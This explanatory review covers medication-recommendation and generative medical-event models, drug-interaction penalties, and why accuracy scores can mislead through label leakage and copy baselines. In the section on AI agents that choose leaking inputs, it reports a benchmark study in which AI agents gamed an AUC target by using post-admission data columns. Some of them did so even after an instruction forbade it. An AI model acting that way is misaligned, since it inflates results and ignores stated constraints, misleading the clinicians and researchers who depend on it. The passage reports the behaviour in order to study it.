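EviDrug improves predictions for both continued and new drugs, with larger gains on continued drugs in the two American databases and on new drugs in SICdb. The gap between continued and new drugs is far larger than any gap between models. A "new" drug is new only to this hospital's records, and the patient may have taken it at home for years. COGNet scored lowest of all the methods on new drugs in both NWICU and SICdb, which fits its reliance on copying.

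A patient's history improves predictions more when it is longer. When Li and colleagues removed the history from EviDrug, its F1 on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.034 for patients with one or two earlier visits and by 0.066 for those with at least six. On NWICU, it fell by 0.078 and 0.134. However, the team behind RAREMed, a model for patients with rare diseases, found that history sometimes lowers scores.

Retrieving similar patients added much less. Li and colleagues measured the effect with average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks the recorded drugs above the others. Without the retrieved patients, average precision fell by 0.011 on MIMIC-IV, by 0.003 on NWICU and not at all on SICdb. MIMIC-IV has by far the most patients, so a close match may be easier to find there.

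EviDrug predicted four of the six drug classes recorded for one NWICU patient, along with three that were not recorded. The patient's score was close to the median for people with 6 to 10 previous drug classes, so this example gives an idea of typical quality.

Li and colleagues call this medication recommendation, but they describe the test more exactly when they say that the model "reconstructs" the drugs of each patient's last recorded visit from that visit's codes and the earlier history.

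### How a drug order becomes tokens

Doctor AI forecast one visit ahead. A generative event model predicts one event at a time, adding each to the patient's record before predicting the next. It can therefore generate months of possible future care, including diagnoses, laboratory tests, drug orders and the gaps between visits.

The largest published examples come from Epic Systems, an American company that sells health-record software. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records from the health systems that use this software. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, selected 118 million adults from Cosmos, with 115 billion events between 2012 and 2025, and trained three models called Comet. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe a larger successor that draws on records from 191 million patients,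 49 million of them children.

Both are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each prediction, a transformer uses attention to draw directly on every earlier item in its input, up to a fixed limit, whereas a GRU relies on a running summary, its hidden state. The items are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 7,105 entries for Comet.

One event can take several tokens. Comet splits a drug's full ATC code into three tokens, and Curiosity adds three more, as in this order for apixaban, Mrs Hale's anticoagulant.

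| Part of the order | Token content | Comet | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic group | B01, antithrombotic drugs | yes | yes |
| Chemical subgroup | AF, direct factor Xa inhibitors | yes | yes |
| Substance | 02, apixaban | yes | yes |
| Route and form | by mouth, tablet | no | yes |
| Dose and strength | 5 mg | no | yes |
| Frequency and quantity | twice a day, with the number of authorised supplies | no | yes |

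Because related drugs share their first tokens, Curiosity can use what it learned about one anticoagulant when it predicts another. The extra tokens also let it distinguish a low-dose tablet from a high-dose infusion of the same drug. Nagarathnam and colleagues number the combinations of route and form separately for each drug, and do the same for dose and frequency. They leave out combinations that occur fewer than 10,000 times, which affects less than 1% of the data.

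The position of an event in the sequence also matters, because the model predicts each event from the events before it. Comet places each laboratory result at the time of the blood draw. If a doctor ordered a drug while the result was still pending, the result would come before the order in the sequence, which is a form of label leakage. Curiosity has a token for sample collection and places the result at the time the laboratory reported it.

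The timing of diagnoses remains a problem in Comet. Cosmos records only the day of each one, so Waxler and colleagues place diagnoses at the start of the encounter, even if the doctor made the diagnosis hours after ordering the first drug.

### From sampled futures to probabilities

To forecast, the model takes a patient's history and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats the process until the simulated encounter ends or the sequence reaches a length limit. Another run from the same history can give a different future.

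An event's predicted probability is the share of simulated runs that contain it. If Comet simulates an admission for Mrs Hale 20 times and 14 runs include an apixaban order, the predicted probability is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. With 20 runs, the smallest probability above zero is 0.05, so rare events need more runs. Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of runs and began to level off at around 64 in some tasks.

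Some runs reach the length limit before the end of the prediction period. Suppose 60 runs are used to estimate a patient's risk of having a stroke within two years. Of these, 12 contain a stroke in that time, 40 reach two years without one, and 8 stop earlier without one. Waxler and colleagues would leave out the 8 incomplete runs, which gives a risk of 12 ÷ 52 = 0.23. Runs with many events reach the limit sooner, so the method tends to discard futures with a lot of care. Nagarathnam and colleagues list this among the limitations of their evaluation.

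### Comet against repeating the past

Waxler and colleagues tested how well Comet forecasts everything that happens in a single encounter. They randomly chose 10,000 each of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions from patients outside the training data. The model received the patient's history, the type of encounter, the department's specialty and any main complaint, then simulated each encounter 20 times. A predicted drug counted as correct only if its full ATC code matched a recorded one.

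This is harder than medication recommendation because the model isn't given the encounter's diagnoses. Its only information about Mrs Hale's November admission might be that she arrived short of breath.

For comparison, the researchers filled each encounter with the patient's own events from various earlier periods. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. A perfect forecast scores 1.

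Nagarathnam and colleagues later repeated the test with a stronger comparison. They tried eight lengths of earlier history, from one month to the full record, and reported the best for each type of encounter. The table gives the scores for drugs ordered for adults, including those of Comet's largest version and its successor.

| Encounter | Past events, 2025 test | Past events, 2026 test | Comet | Curiosity |
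|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office visit | 0.075 | 0.265 | 0.251 | 0.320 |
| Emergency visit | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Hospital admission | 0.320 | 0.367 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

In the 2025 test, Comet's score for office visits was more than three times that of a baseline that repeated past events. The 2026 baseline scores slightly higher than Comet, so most of Comet's lead probably came from comparing it with a weak baseline. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the 2026 baseline used a different random sample of 5,000 encounters of each type. Curiosity scores only 0.055 higher than the 2026 baseline.

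In emergency visits and admissions, both models still do far better than the stronger baseline. These patients need drugs for a new problem that isn't in their history. Many office prescriptions probably renew existing drugs, so the old drug list is hard to beat.

Curiosity also forecasts which drugs patients will report taking. It scored 0.127 for office visits, against 0.124 for a baseline that repeats the past, and 0.212 against 0.178 for hospital admissions. It did worse than the baseline for two groups of children in emergency visits. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to fill gaps in a drug list, though that task differs a little because a nurse would already have part of the current list.

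### How much comes from size?

Waxler and colleagues trained Comet in three sizes, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion weights. The score for drugs in office visits rose with size, from 0.176 to 0.195 to 0.251, and the scores for the other encounters also rose with size. They also tested partly trained versions and found that scores on clinical tasks improved smoothly as the error in predicting the next token fell. Most of these scores had not levelled off.

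This is good evidence for larger networks and longer training, but weaker evidence for more patients. The largest Comet model trained on its 136 billion tokens about twelve times, while the smallest trained on only two-thirds of them, once. Curiosity differs from Comet in its number of weights (4.3 billion), patients, tokens and training method, so the gain from 0.251 to 0.320 can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Curiosity also accepts inputs of up to 16,384 tokens, twice Comet's limit, so it cuts off less of a long history.

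Larger models did not always predict better than specialised ones. Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models trained for one outcome at a time, often sets of decision trees that ignored the order of events. For patients on treatment for high blood lipids, these simpler models predicted strokes, heart attacks, heart failure and artery disease over one and three years better than the largest Comet model. Comet was better for most outcomes of diabetes.

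The results also come from the same health systems and years as the training data. Waxler and colleagues held out a random tenth of patients, which tests the model on new people but not on later practice. They list testing on later years as future work.

Comet's developers describe its output as predictions and simulated timelines. They leave to future work questions such as what would happen if a patient started metformin today. Nagarathnam and colleagues add that predicting what followed a recorded change of treatment does not estimate the effect of making that change. Neither group presents its simulated drug orders as advice on what to prescribe.

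### A simulator from one Tokyo hospital

In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on far fewer patients than Comet used, about 340,000 from the University of Tokyo Hospital, but represented their records in more detail. Comet sorts each laboratory value into one of ten ranges and each time gap into a broad interval, while the Tokyo model generates actual values with their units, and times to the minute.

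Its test also comes closer to how a hospital would use such a model. The training records ended in December 2022, and the test covered 12,606 admissions in 2023. At noon on each day of a stay, up to day 30, the researchers gave the model the patient's record so far and simulated the next week 256 times. They simulated about 26.5 million weeks in total, and each starting point took about eight seconds of computing.

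Akagi and colleagues first compared how often events occurred in the simulated and the real weeks. For the 293 most common drug codes, the correlation between simulated and real frequencies was above 0.98. But a model could reproduce a hospital's overall drug use and still assign the drugs to the wrong patients, so the researchers built a baseline that copied the event frequencies of 2022 and ignored the individual patient. The simulator matched the real frequencies more closely than this baseline did for drugs, diagnoses and laboratory tests.

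They then used the 256 simulations to estimate the probabilities of eight events, including blood transfusions and orders for drugs against MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. For each event, they divided the number of cases that occurred by the number the model had predicted. The ratios were close to 1.0, so the predicted totals were about right. The model also ranked patients by risk better than chance.

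Akagi and colleagues call the model a simulator and hope such tools will one day help with treatment planning and virtual clinical trials. Their test shows that the model forecasts what this hospital will do.

### Language models that read the notes

Codes leave out much of what a doctor writes down, such as how severe a symptom is, why an earlier drug was stopped or what the patient prefers. A language model can take these notes as input. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, LAMO, that gives a language model the coded diagnoses and procedures together with text about the patient.

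Fan and colleagues object that most such systems still judge each drug separately and then collect the ones with high scores. Their system, FLAME, starts the same way but then edits the list as a whole. It uses a version of the language model Llama that has 8 billion weights and additional medical training.

1. A first model receives the patient's record and one candidate drug, and answers yes or no. It repeats this for every drug in the training data, and the drugs with a yes form a draft list.
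2. A second model receives the record and the draft, and names drugs to add.
3. The same model receives the record and the draft again, and names drugs to remove.

Alongside the words for each diagnosis, procedure and drug, FLAME's language model also receives embeddings from older networks trained on coded records, including MICRON's for diagnoses and procedures. The text gives detail about the individual patient, and the embeddings add patterns learned from thousands of other records.

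Fan and colleagues train the editing model with reinforcement learning. In the standard method they build on, the model writes several drug lists for each patient, and training shifts it towards the lists that score above the group's average. Every drug in a list gets the same credit, including the bad ones. FLAME adds a reward for each drug, equal to the change in the list's score when that drug is added or removed. The score is the Jaccard score minus penalties for drug interactions and for names that are not on the candidate list.

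Suppose the draft for Mrs Hale's November visit contains lisinopril, the diabetes drugs, a high-ceiling diuretic and potassium. Its Jaccard score against her five recorded drug classes is 0.50. Adding an anticoagulant raises the score to 0.67, so the reward for that drug is 0.17. Adding an acid-suppressing drug, which is not in the record, then lowers the score to 0.57, for a reward of −0.10. The standard method would give both drugs the same credit for the overall gain of 0.07. In the removal step, removing potassium from the original draft raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60, for a reward of 0.10. The model gets that reward whatever Mrs Hale's potassium level was, because her doctors did not order potassium.

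Fan and colleagues tested FLAME on MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at many American hospitals. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, and good results on patients from later years and other hospitals. How much the notes contribute to these results depends on when doctors wrote them. FLAME's input includes the note from the current visit, and a discharge summary usually lists the drugs the patient received. Unless the developers remove those passages, the input can contain the drugs the model is supposed to predict.

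Fan and colleagues call FLAME's output a recommendation, but they formally define the task as producing a drug set that is close to the recorded prescription, which they call the "ground-truth prescription", and has few dangerous interactions. Apart from the limit on interactions, FLAME therefore has the same target as EviDrug. Li and colleagues compared EviDrug with twelve methods, none of which is a language model, so their results do not show whether notes would add anything to codes and a long history.

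## Can a model be trained to avoid dangerous drug combinations?

A model trained only on recorded prescriptions also learns the harmful combinations in them. To counter this, researchers usually use a list of drug pairs that interact, meaning that one drug changes the effect of the other or that the two cause harm together. During training, they penalise predictions that contain a listed pair. Afterwards, they count the listed pairs that remain in the model's predictions, and this count is usually the only measure of safety they report.

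### The DDI rate

The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate is the share of drug pairs in a predicted set that appear on a list of known interactions. A set of n drugs contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so eight drugs form 28 pairs. If two of these pairs are on the list, the DDI rate is 2 ÷ 28 = 7.1%.

Papers differ in how they summarize this across patients. Suppose a second patient gets only two drugs, and they interact. Her rate is 100%, so the average over the two patients is 54%. Li and colleagues instead pool all patients' drug pairs, which gives 3 interacting pairs out of 29, or 10%. Zhang and colleagues report the share of drug sets that contain at least one interaction, which is 100%.

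The list of dangerous drug pairs also varies between studies. Many groups use TWOSIDES, a database of side effects from drug combinations, drawn from reports of suspected reactions. Li and colleagues converted its drug pairs into pairs of ATC level-3 classes. Zhang and colleagues collected their pairs from the website drugs.com.

### LEAP: no reward for a set with an interaction

In LEAP's second round of training, a predicted set of drugs with a listed interaction earns zero instead of its Jaccard score. The rule also covers pairs of a drug and a disease. For example, lisinopril can harm a fetus, so a set that includes it should earn zero if the patient is pregnant.

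Zhang and colleagues considered a simpler fix, deleting one of the conflicting drugs from the finished prescription, but rejected it because it often leaves a disease untreated. Their reward has a similar weakness, as it favours leaving a disease untreated over treating it with a safer drug that isn't in the record. Suppose a doctor prescribed five drugs, two of which interact. A model that reproduces all five scores 0. If it leaves out one of the interacting drugs, it scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and if it replaces that drug with a safer one that isn't in the record, it scores 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67.

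On the Sutter outpatient records, the share of recommended sets with a drug–drug interaction was as follows.

| Method | Sets with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Most frequent drugs for each disease | 12.06% |
| Plain neural network with a threshold | 3.51% |
| LEAP before reinforcement learning | 2.41% |
| LEAP | 0.23% |

The second round of training cut the share of drug sets with an adverse interaction from 2.41% to 0.23%, a reduction of about 90%, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues give in their results. In their abstract, however, they state that LEAP removes 99.8% of adverse interactions. That number matches the share of sets without interactions after the second round (100 − 0.23 = 99.77%), which was already 97.6% before it.

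Interactions are also easy to avoid in the Sutter data, because visits average fewer than two drugs and a set with one drug has no pairs that could interact. Zhang and colleagues report no interaction results for MIMIC-III, whose patients receive many more drugs, and they don't say how often the Sutter doctors' own prescriptions contained an interaction.

### SafeDrug: a target rate

The *SafeDrug* researchers pointed out that doctors' prescriptions contain interactions too, so a model that imitates them more closely may end up with a higher DDI rate. Their network scores all drugs at once, using the structure of the drug molecules as well as the patient's codes. Its training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

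total error = β × prediction error + (1 − β) × interaction error

The prediction error measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded prescription. To calculate the interaction error, the program multiplies the probabilities of the two drugs in every listed pair and adds up the products. If the drugs in a pair have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.40. Lowering the second probability to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.08.

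The weight β depends on a target rate that the developer chooses. Mulyadi and Suk (2023), in *Knowledge-Induced Medicine Prescribing Network for Medication Recommendation*, adopt this approach for their own model, KindMed, and write out the rule. If a patient's DDI rate is at or below the target, β is 1 and only the prediction error counts. Above the target,

β = 1 − (rate − target) ÷ 0.05, but never less than 0.

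They use a target of 8% on MIMIC-III. PyHealth, a software library for health-record models, uses the same target and the same 0.05 as defaults for SafeDrug. With these settings, an interaction rate of 10% gives β = 0.6. At 13% or more, β is 0 and training does not use what the doctor prescribed for that patient.

On MIMIC-III, SafeDrug's DDI rate was 19.43% lower than that of earlier methods in relative terms, and its Jaccard score was 2.88% higher.

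### EviDrug: adjusting the penalty after each epoch

A target of 8% may suit one hospital and not another, so Li and colleagues set EviDrug's target relative to its own starting point. Once the model has learned to predict prescriptions, they measure the DDI rate of its predictions on a fixed sample of training visits, one per patient. The target is 90% of that rate. Training then continues for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with an added penalty for interactions. After each epoch they measure the rate again and adjust the weight of the penalty:

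new weight = old weight + step size × (measured rate − target)

If the starting rate is 6.0%, the target is 5.4%. A measured rate of 5.7% then raises the weight for the next epoch, and a rate of 5.0% lowers it.

The measured rate of dangerous combinations is too coarse to guide training within an epoch. When the threshold for prescribing a drug is 0.3, raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.20 changes neither the prescription nor the rate. Li and colleagues therefore train with a smooth version of the rate, in which a drug near the threshold counts as partly selected.

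They also work out that this penalty lowers the score of a drug that interacts with the other selected drugs more often than the average pair does, and raises the score of a drug that interacts less often. It can raise a score because the DDI rate is the fraction of selected pairs that interact. Adding a ninth drug with no interactions to the set of eight, for example, lowers the rate from 7.1% to 2 ÷ 36 = 5.6%, although both interacting pairs are still there.

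At the end, the researchers keep the version with the lowest DDI rate on validation patients, provided accuracy has barely fallen and the average number of drugs has changed by at most 10%. The table compares this procedure with the same amount of training without a penalty, and with penalties of constant weight.

| Penalty | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.74% | 11.27% | 12.60% |
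| Constant weight of 0.1 | 4.91% | 10.28% | 11.79% |
| Constant weight of 1 | 5.95% | 11.70% | 12.89% |
| Adjusted after each epoch | 5.22% | 10.43% | 11.81% |

Adjusting the penalty lowered the DDI rate by 6% to 9% in relative terms, with almost no change in F1. But a constant weight of 0.1 did at least as well in all three databases, with F1 scores within 0.001 of the adjusted penalty's. With a constant weight of 1, the procedure fell back on the starting model in every run, apparently because the penalised versions lost too much accuracy or changed too much in size. The adjustment seems mainly to save developers from searching for a good weight.

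### Model rates and clinicians' rates

Mulyadi and Suk calculated the DDI rate of the clinicians' prescriptions and compared it with the rates of several models, which they retrained on the same patients.

| Source of the prescription | MIMIC-III, DDI rate | MIMIC-III, drugs per visit | MIMIC-IV, DDI rate | MIMIC-IV, drugs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.5% | 20.4 | 8.6% | 13.8 |
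| LEAP | 7.1% | 18.6 | 8.4% | 14.5 |
| GAMENet | 7.6% | 24.4 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| COGNet | 8.3% | 31.4 | 9.6% | 23.6 |
| SafeDrug | 6.6% | 21.8 | 7.4% | 16.0 |
| KindMed | 6.3% | 20.3 | 6.8% | 15.5 |

LEAP's 7.1% is much higher than its 0.23% on the Sutter data. The first figure counts drug pairs, while the second counts sets of drugs, and the patients behind the first get about ten times as many drugs. Mulyadi and Suk also don't mention the second round of training in their description of LEAP, so they may have skipped it.

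SafeDrug and KindMed, both trained with a target rate of drug-drug interactions (DDIs), recommend combinations with lower DDI rates than clinicians' prescriptions. The model in *HEM-Med* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also had a lower rate on the eICU data, at 8.3% compared with about 11.7% for the recorded prescriptions.

A lower DDI rate than the clinicians' may not be an improvement, depending on why they prescribed the interacting pairs. *SafeDrug* suggests that doctors may have prescribed them by mistake. *GraphDiffMed* (Saxena and Shibata, 2026) replies that some interacting pairs are necessary in intensive care, where staff manage the risk by monitoring the patient, adjusting doses and spacing the drugs out. Some are also necessary outside intensive care. Mrs Hale takes lisinopril and torsemide, which doctors routinely prescribe together for heart failure even though the combination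 can lower blood pressure too far. A model that avoided the pair would have a lower DDI rate but recommend worse treatment for her.

Prescription records rarely show whether a doctor knew about a drug interaction and accepted it, so we can't tell from these data how many interacting combinations were prescribed by mistake.

Saxena and Shibata also use this argument to defend their own model, suggesting that its higher DDI rate (7.2%, against 6.5% for the lowest method in their comparison) can reflect more complete prescriptions. That can't be the full explanation, because CIDGMed, another method in the comparison, lists slightly more drugs (22.5 against 22.1) and has a lower rate of 6.8%.

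### Prescribing less, and prescribing more

The easiest way for a model to avoid interactions is to leave drugs out. Mulyadi and Suk describe a hospital visit by a MIMIC-III patient whose diagnoses included diabetes, kidney disease and cardiac arrest. The doctors prescribed 26 drug classes, with a DDI rate of 8.0% (26 interacting pairs out of 325). KindMed predicted 23 classes, with a rate of 3.95% (10 pairs out of 253). But it missed 10 of the doctors' 26 classes and added 7 others. The DDI rate halved, but it doesn't measure whether the patient could have done without the missing drugs.

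Other results show the same tradeoff between avoiding interactions and accuracy. In the test by Li and colleagues on SICdb, SafeDrug had a lower DDI rate than EviDrug (5.8% against 11.8%) but was less accurate, with a Jaccard score of 0.396 against 0.495. In the eICU test, the language model Reason4Rec had the lowest DDI rate but was less accurate than Xiao and colleagues' model.

The DDI rate can also understate the effect of prescribing too many drugs, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drugs. On MIMIC-III, COGNet's rate is less than one percentage point above the clinicians'. But its typical prescription has about 31 drugs, which form about 470 pairs, while the clinicians' has about 20, which form about 190. COGNet's typical prescription therefore contains roughly 39 interacting pairs, compared with roughly 14 in the clinicians'.

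Comparing models at the same prescription size makes both problems easier to see. The 10% limit in EviDrug's training serves this purpose, and Mulyadi and Suk report the number of drugs per visit for the same reason. KindMed's result on MIMIC-III is more convincing than SafeDrug's because KindMed predicts almost exactly as many drugs as the clinicians prescribed. Li and colleagues also report the number of interacting pairs for patients who had at least 11 drug classes at their previous stay. In MIMIC-IV, EviDrug predicted an average of 28 drug classes and 29 interacting pairs for these patients, even though the DDI rate was only 5.3%.

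However, a model can recommend the same number of drugs and still omit a necessary one by replacing it with a harmless but useless drug.

### Gaps in the lists

Researchers usually store the list as a table with a 1 for each pair known to interact and a 0 for every other pair. The SafeDrug paper defines a 0 as "a safe co-prescription", but it may only mean that nobody has reported a problem. In HADRec, Wang and colleagues enter zeros for drugs that have no interaction data in TWOSIDES. So a drug with few reports, perhaps because it is new, looks safer than an older, well-studied one, and a penalty based on this table can steer a model towards the less-studied drug.

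*GRAIN* (2026) warns that TWOSIDES also inherits the biases of voluntary reporting, in which some reactions are more likely to be reported than others. A low DDI rate is therefore evidence that a model avoids known risks, but it doesn't show that its prescriptions are safe in general.

Sources of interaction data also disagree. According to *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025), one comparison found that Medscape's interaction checker flagged more potential interactions in patients' prescriptions than Drugs.com or Lexicomp did, and that severity ratings for the same interaction often differed. A model can so have a low interaction rate on one list and a higher rate on another.

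The table also has no entry for a class paired with itself, so a model that works with ATC level 3 can't represent an interaction between two drugs of the same class. For example, taking warfarin and apixaban together can cause serious bleeding, but both are anticoagulants in B01A, so in these data they count as one class and form no pair.

Most importantly, a list of drug pairs contains no information about the patient. Metformin is dangerous in severe kidney failure even if the patient takes no other drug, and penicillin can kill someone who is allergic to it. Neither error changes the DDI rate, and neither does a dose that is ten times too high. LEAP's drug–disease pairs cover part of this problem, but only for conditions recorded in the patient's diagnosis codes.

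### Severity weights and checks on the patient

The plain DDI rate gives a minor interaction the same weight as a life-threatening one. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) instead gives minor interactions a weight of 0.1, moderate ones 0.4 and severe ones 1.0. For the set of eight drugs with two interacting pairs, the result is 2 ÷ 28 = 7.1% if both interactions are severe, and 0.2 ÷ 28 = 0.7% if both are minor. The result depends heavily on the chosen weights, which make ten minor interactions count as much as one severe one.

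Xiao and colleagues also take into account how often doctors prescribe the two drugs together. Their penalty for a pair is

severity × (1 − confidence that the pair is in common use)

Suppose a severe interaction has a severity of 1. If doctors often prescribe the pair together and the confidence is 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. If they rarely do and the confidence is 0.1, the penalty is 0.9. The penalty is therefore small for combinations that doctors accept on purpose, such as Mrs Hale's lisinopril and torsemide, but it is also small for a harmful pair that many hospitals prescribe out of habit.

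When Xiao and colleagues removed the part of their system that applies this penalty while choosing the final set, the DDI rate rose from 8.3% to 12.5%. The Jaccard score also fell, from 0.325 to 0.284, so in this case avoiding interactions did not reduce accuracy. They measured safety with the plain DDI rate, which doesn't show whether the severe interactions were the ones that disappeared.

*MedConsultBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, counts only drug pairs whose interaction is rated major or contraindicated. A separate score measures the share of prescribed drugs that conflict with the patient's condition, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller in advanced kidney disease or a statin in active liver disease. Both scores cover only the drugs prescribed, so if a model left out Mrs Hale's apixaban, which protects her from a stroke, her prescription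 would still pass both checks.

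## What do the accuracy scores measure?

On MIMIC-IV, the best of the models described so far has an average Jaccard score of about 0.50. This score measures how closely the predictions match the recorded prescriptions, not whether those prescriptions were right. The usual tests also make a match easier to achieve than it would be on a ward, and the most basic reason is timing.

### Codes from after discharge

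Because coders assign diagnoses at discharge, a model that uses a visit's codes to predict events during that visit is prone to label leakage. In December 2025, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues showed how much this can distort a score in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. They trained three models on 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions of 180,640 patients to predict death in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, reached an AUC of 0.976, meaning it ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 98% of the time. This was better than published models that also used much of the rest of the record. But the most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which mostly describe a death that is under way or has already happened.

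Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with the most cited per year. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same admission, and 37 of those (40.2%) used that admission's codes as input, which MIMIC's documentation warns against.

### What late codes do to drug prediction

Ramadan and colleagues studied deaths rather than drugs, but most medication recommendation models have the same design. They take a visit's codes as input and predict that visit's drugs.

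Suppose Mrs Hale catches pneumonia on the sixth day of her November stay. Her doctors order an antibiotic, and after she goes home a coder adds pneumonia to her list of diagnoses. A model given this list can predict the antibiotic, and the test counts the prediction as correct. But a doctor running the model on the day she arrived could not have entered pneumonia, because she did not have it yet.

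Some codes almost identify the drug, such as Z79.01, the ICD-10 code for long-term use of anticoagulants. If a coder adds it to Mrs Hale's list because she went home on apixaban, the model can predict an anticoagulant without having learned anything about atrial fibrillation.

Predicting every drug in a hospital stay from the final list of diagnosis codes corresponds to checking a finished record for missing drugs, where codes added late are legitimate evidence. It doesn't correspond to any real prescribing decision, because a doctor never has the final list of codes while every drug is still left to choose.

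Late codes probably inflate accuracy scores less for drugs than for mortality, and affect some drugs more than others. Ramadan and colleagues accept that doctors know some diagnoses from the start, such as a broken limb or diabetes recorded at an earlier visit. Removing late codes should therefore lower accuracy only slightly for insulin and most for drugs that treat complications. Researchers can't measure the exact effect in MIMIC, because it has no time stamps for diagnosis codes and no problem lists, which doctors update during a stay. A model can avoid late codes by using only codes from earlier visits, but then it has no information about why the patient is in hospital now.

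### Hindsight in clinical notes

Language models that read notes have a similar problem, because doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the case turned out. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured the effect on diagnosis. They took 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, described each one in four ways, and asked four language models to choose the main diagnosis from 50 groups.

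| Text given to the model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Triage record, plus medical history from before the admission | 25.4% |
| Case summary by a language model, in the style of existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Developers of such benchmarks usually try to prevent leaks by removing the name of the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis names from all the texts, the gap stayed the same. The summaries still contained words such as "melena" (black stools), a sign of bleeding in the gut.

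The gap of 14 to 20 percentage points is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor who talked to the patient on arrival would also have learned some of these details. MIMIC contains no notes from that moment. With a differently worded prompt, the gap shrank to between 7 and 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six AI agents that could order examinations before making a diagnosis. All six scored higher with the benchmark-style texts, but their ranking barely changed. If the same is true of prescribing, a test based on discharge summaries can still show which of two models is better, even though both scores are too high. Scores may well be inflated more for prescribing than for diagnosis, since discharge summaries usually list the patient's drugs.

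### AI agents that choose leaking inputs

Leaks can also enter when no researcher selects the inputs. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build clinical prediction models on their own. The agents had to predict deaths in hospital from artificial patient data. Some of the columns, such as length of stay and procedures, contained information from after the moment of prediction.

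When the instructions asked only for the highest possible AUC, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra used leaking columns in all 10 of their runs. Neither agent used them in any of 10 runs when the instructions added that the model must predict at admission. In an August 2026 test with the same added instruction, agents running on older models still used leaking columns, in 9 of 10 runs with DeepSeek V3 and 4 of 10 with GPT-4o.

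Bao and colleagues also measured the effect of a leak on 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV. The leaking columns raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07. Only 2% of these patients died, and most survivors were easy to tell apart from them, so the AUC was already high without the leak. The precision-recall curve depends much more on the patients with the highest predicted risk, where the leaked information helped most. Readers could therefore miss a serious leak if a paper reports only an AUC, as Bajor and Lasko did for their drug model.

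After Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns, a filter that looked for suspicious names caught none of them, while a program that checked when each column's data became available caught all of them.

In the MIMIC-IV test, the model made its predictions 24 hours after admission, and Bao and colleagues treated procedures as leaked information. But many drug models, including Wang and colleagues' HADRec, use procedures as inputs.

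Some hospitals flag diagnosis codes for conditions that were present on admission. Researchers disagree about whether this flag makes the codes usable for prediction. Bao and colleagues treat flagged diagnoses as available at admission. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders assign the flag only after coding the condition, so it doesn't show that anyone knew about the condition on the first day. They recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that the hospital's system had stored by then.

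### Copying the last prescription

Suppose a patient had ten drugs on her list at the last visit and has eleven at this one, and eight of them are the same. A program that simply copies the old list scores

8 ÷ (10 + 11 − 8) = 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62

on the Jaccard score. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.73. It needs no diagnoses and no training. With only seven drugs in common, it would still score 7 ÷ 14 = 0.50, about the same as EviDrug's average on MIMIC-IV.

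The lists in this example are invented, and real overlap varies from patient to patient. But *Change Matters* (2021), the paper that introduced MICRON, reports that drugs overlap more than diagnoses do from one visit to the next.

To find out how much a trained model adds, researchers would have to score the copied list on the same patients. They usually compare the model with other trained models instead. Wu and colleagues, for example, compared COGNet with LEAP, GAMENet, MICRON and SafeDrug. Comparing a model with a rule that repeats past events can matter. On Epic's data, an improved version of that rule scored slightly higher than Comet for drugs ordered at office visits.

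The choice of which visits to score also affects how much copying can help. *Change Matters* and *SafeDrug* both exclude patients with a single visit. *Change Matters* starts scoring at a patient's second visit, when there is always an earlier list to copy. *SafeDrug* averages over all of a patient's visits, including the first, when there is nothing to copy.

Separate scores for drugs the patient has had before and drugs new to the patient are more informative than a combined score. EviDrug, for example, did much worse on new drugs. Hama and colleagues describe a similar pattern for diagnoses in their systematic review. DL-BERT, a transformer that predicts a patient's next diagnoses, lost about half of its precision on diseases new to the patient.

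### The same list for everyone

A model can also score well by predicting what most patients get. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* compares SEMPA, a system built on language models, with four older methods on 100 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. One of the older methods, GAMENet, predicted almost the same 25 drugs for nearly every patient. It still had a Jaccard score of 0.301, while SafeDrug, the best of the four, scored 0.307 and RETAIN scored 0.294. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

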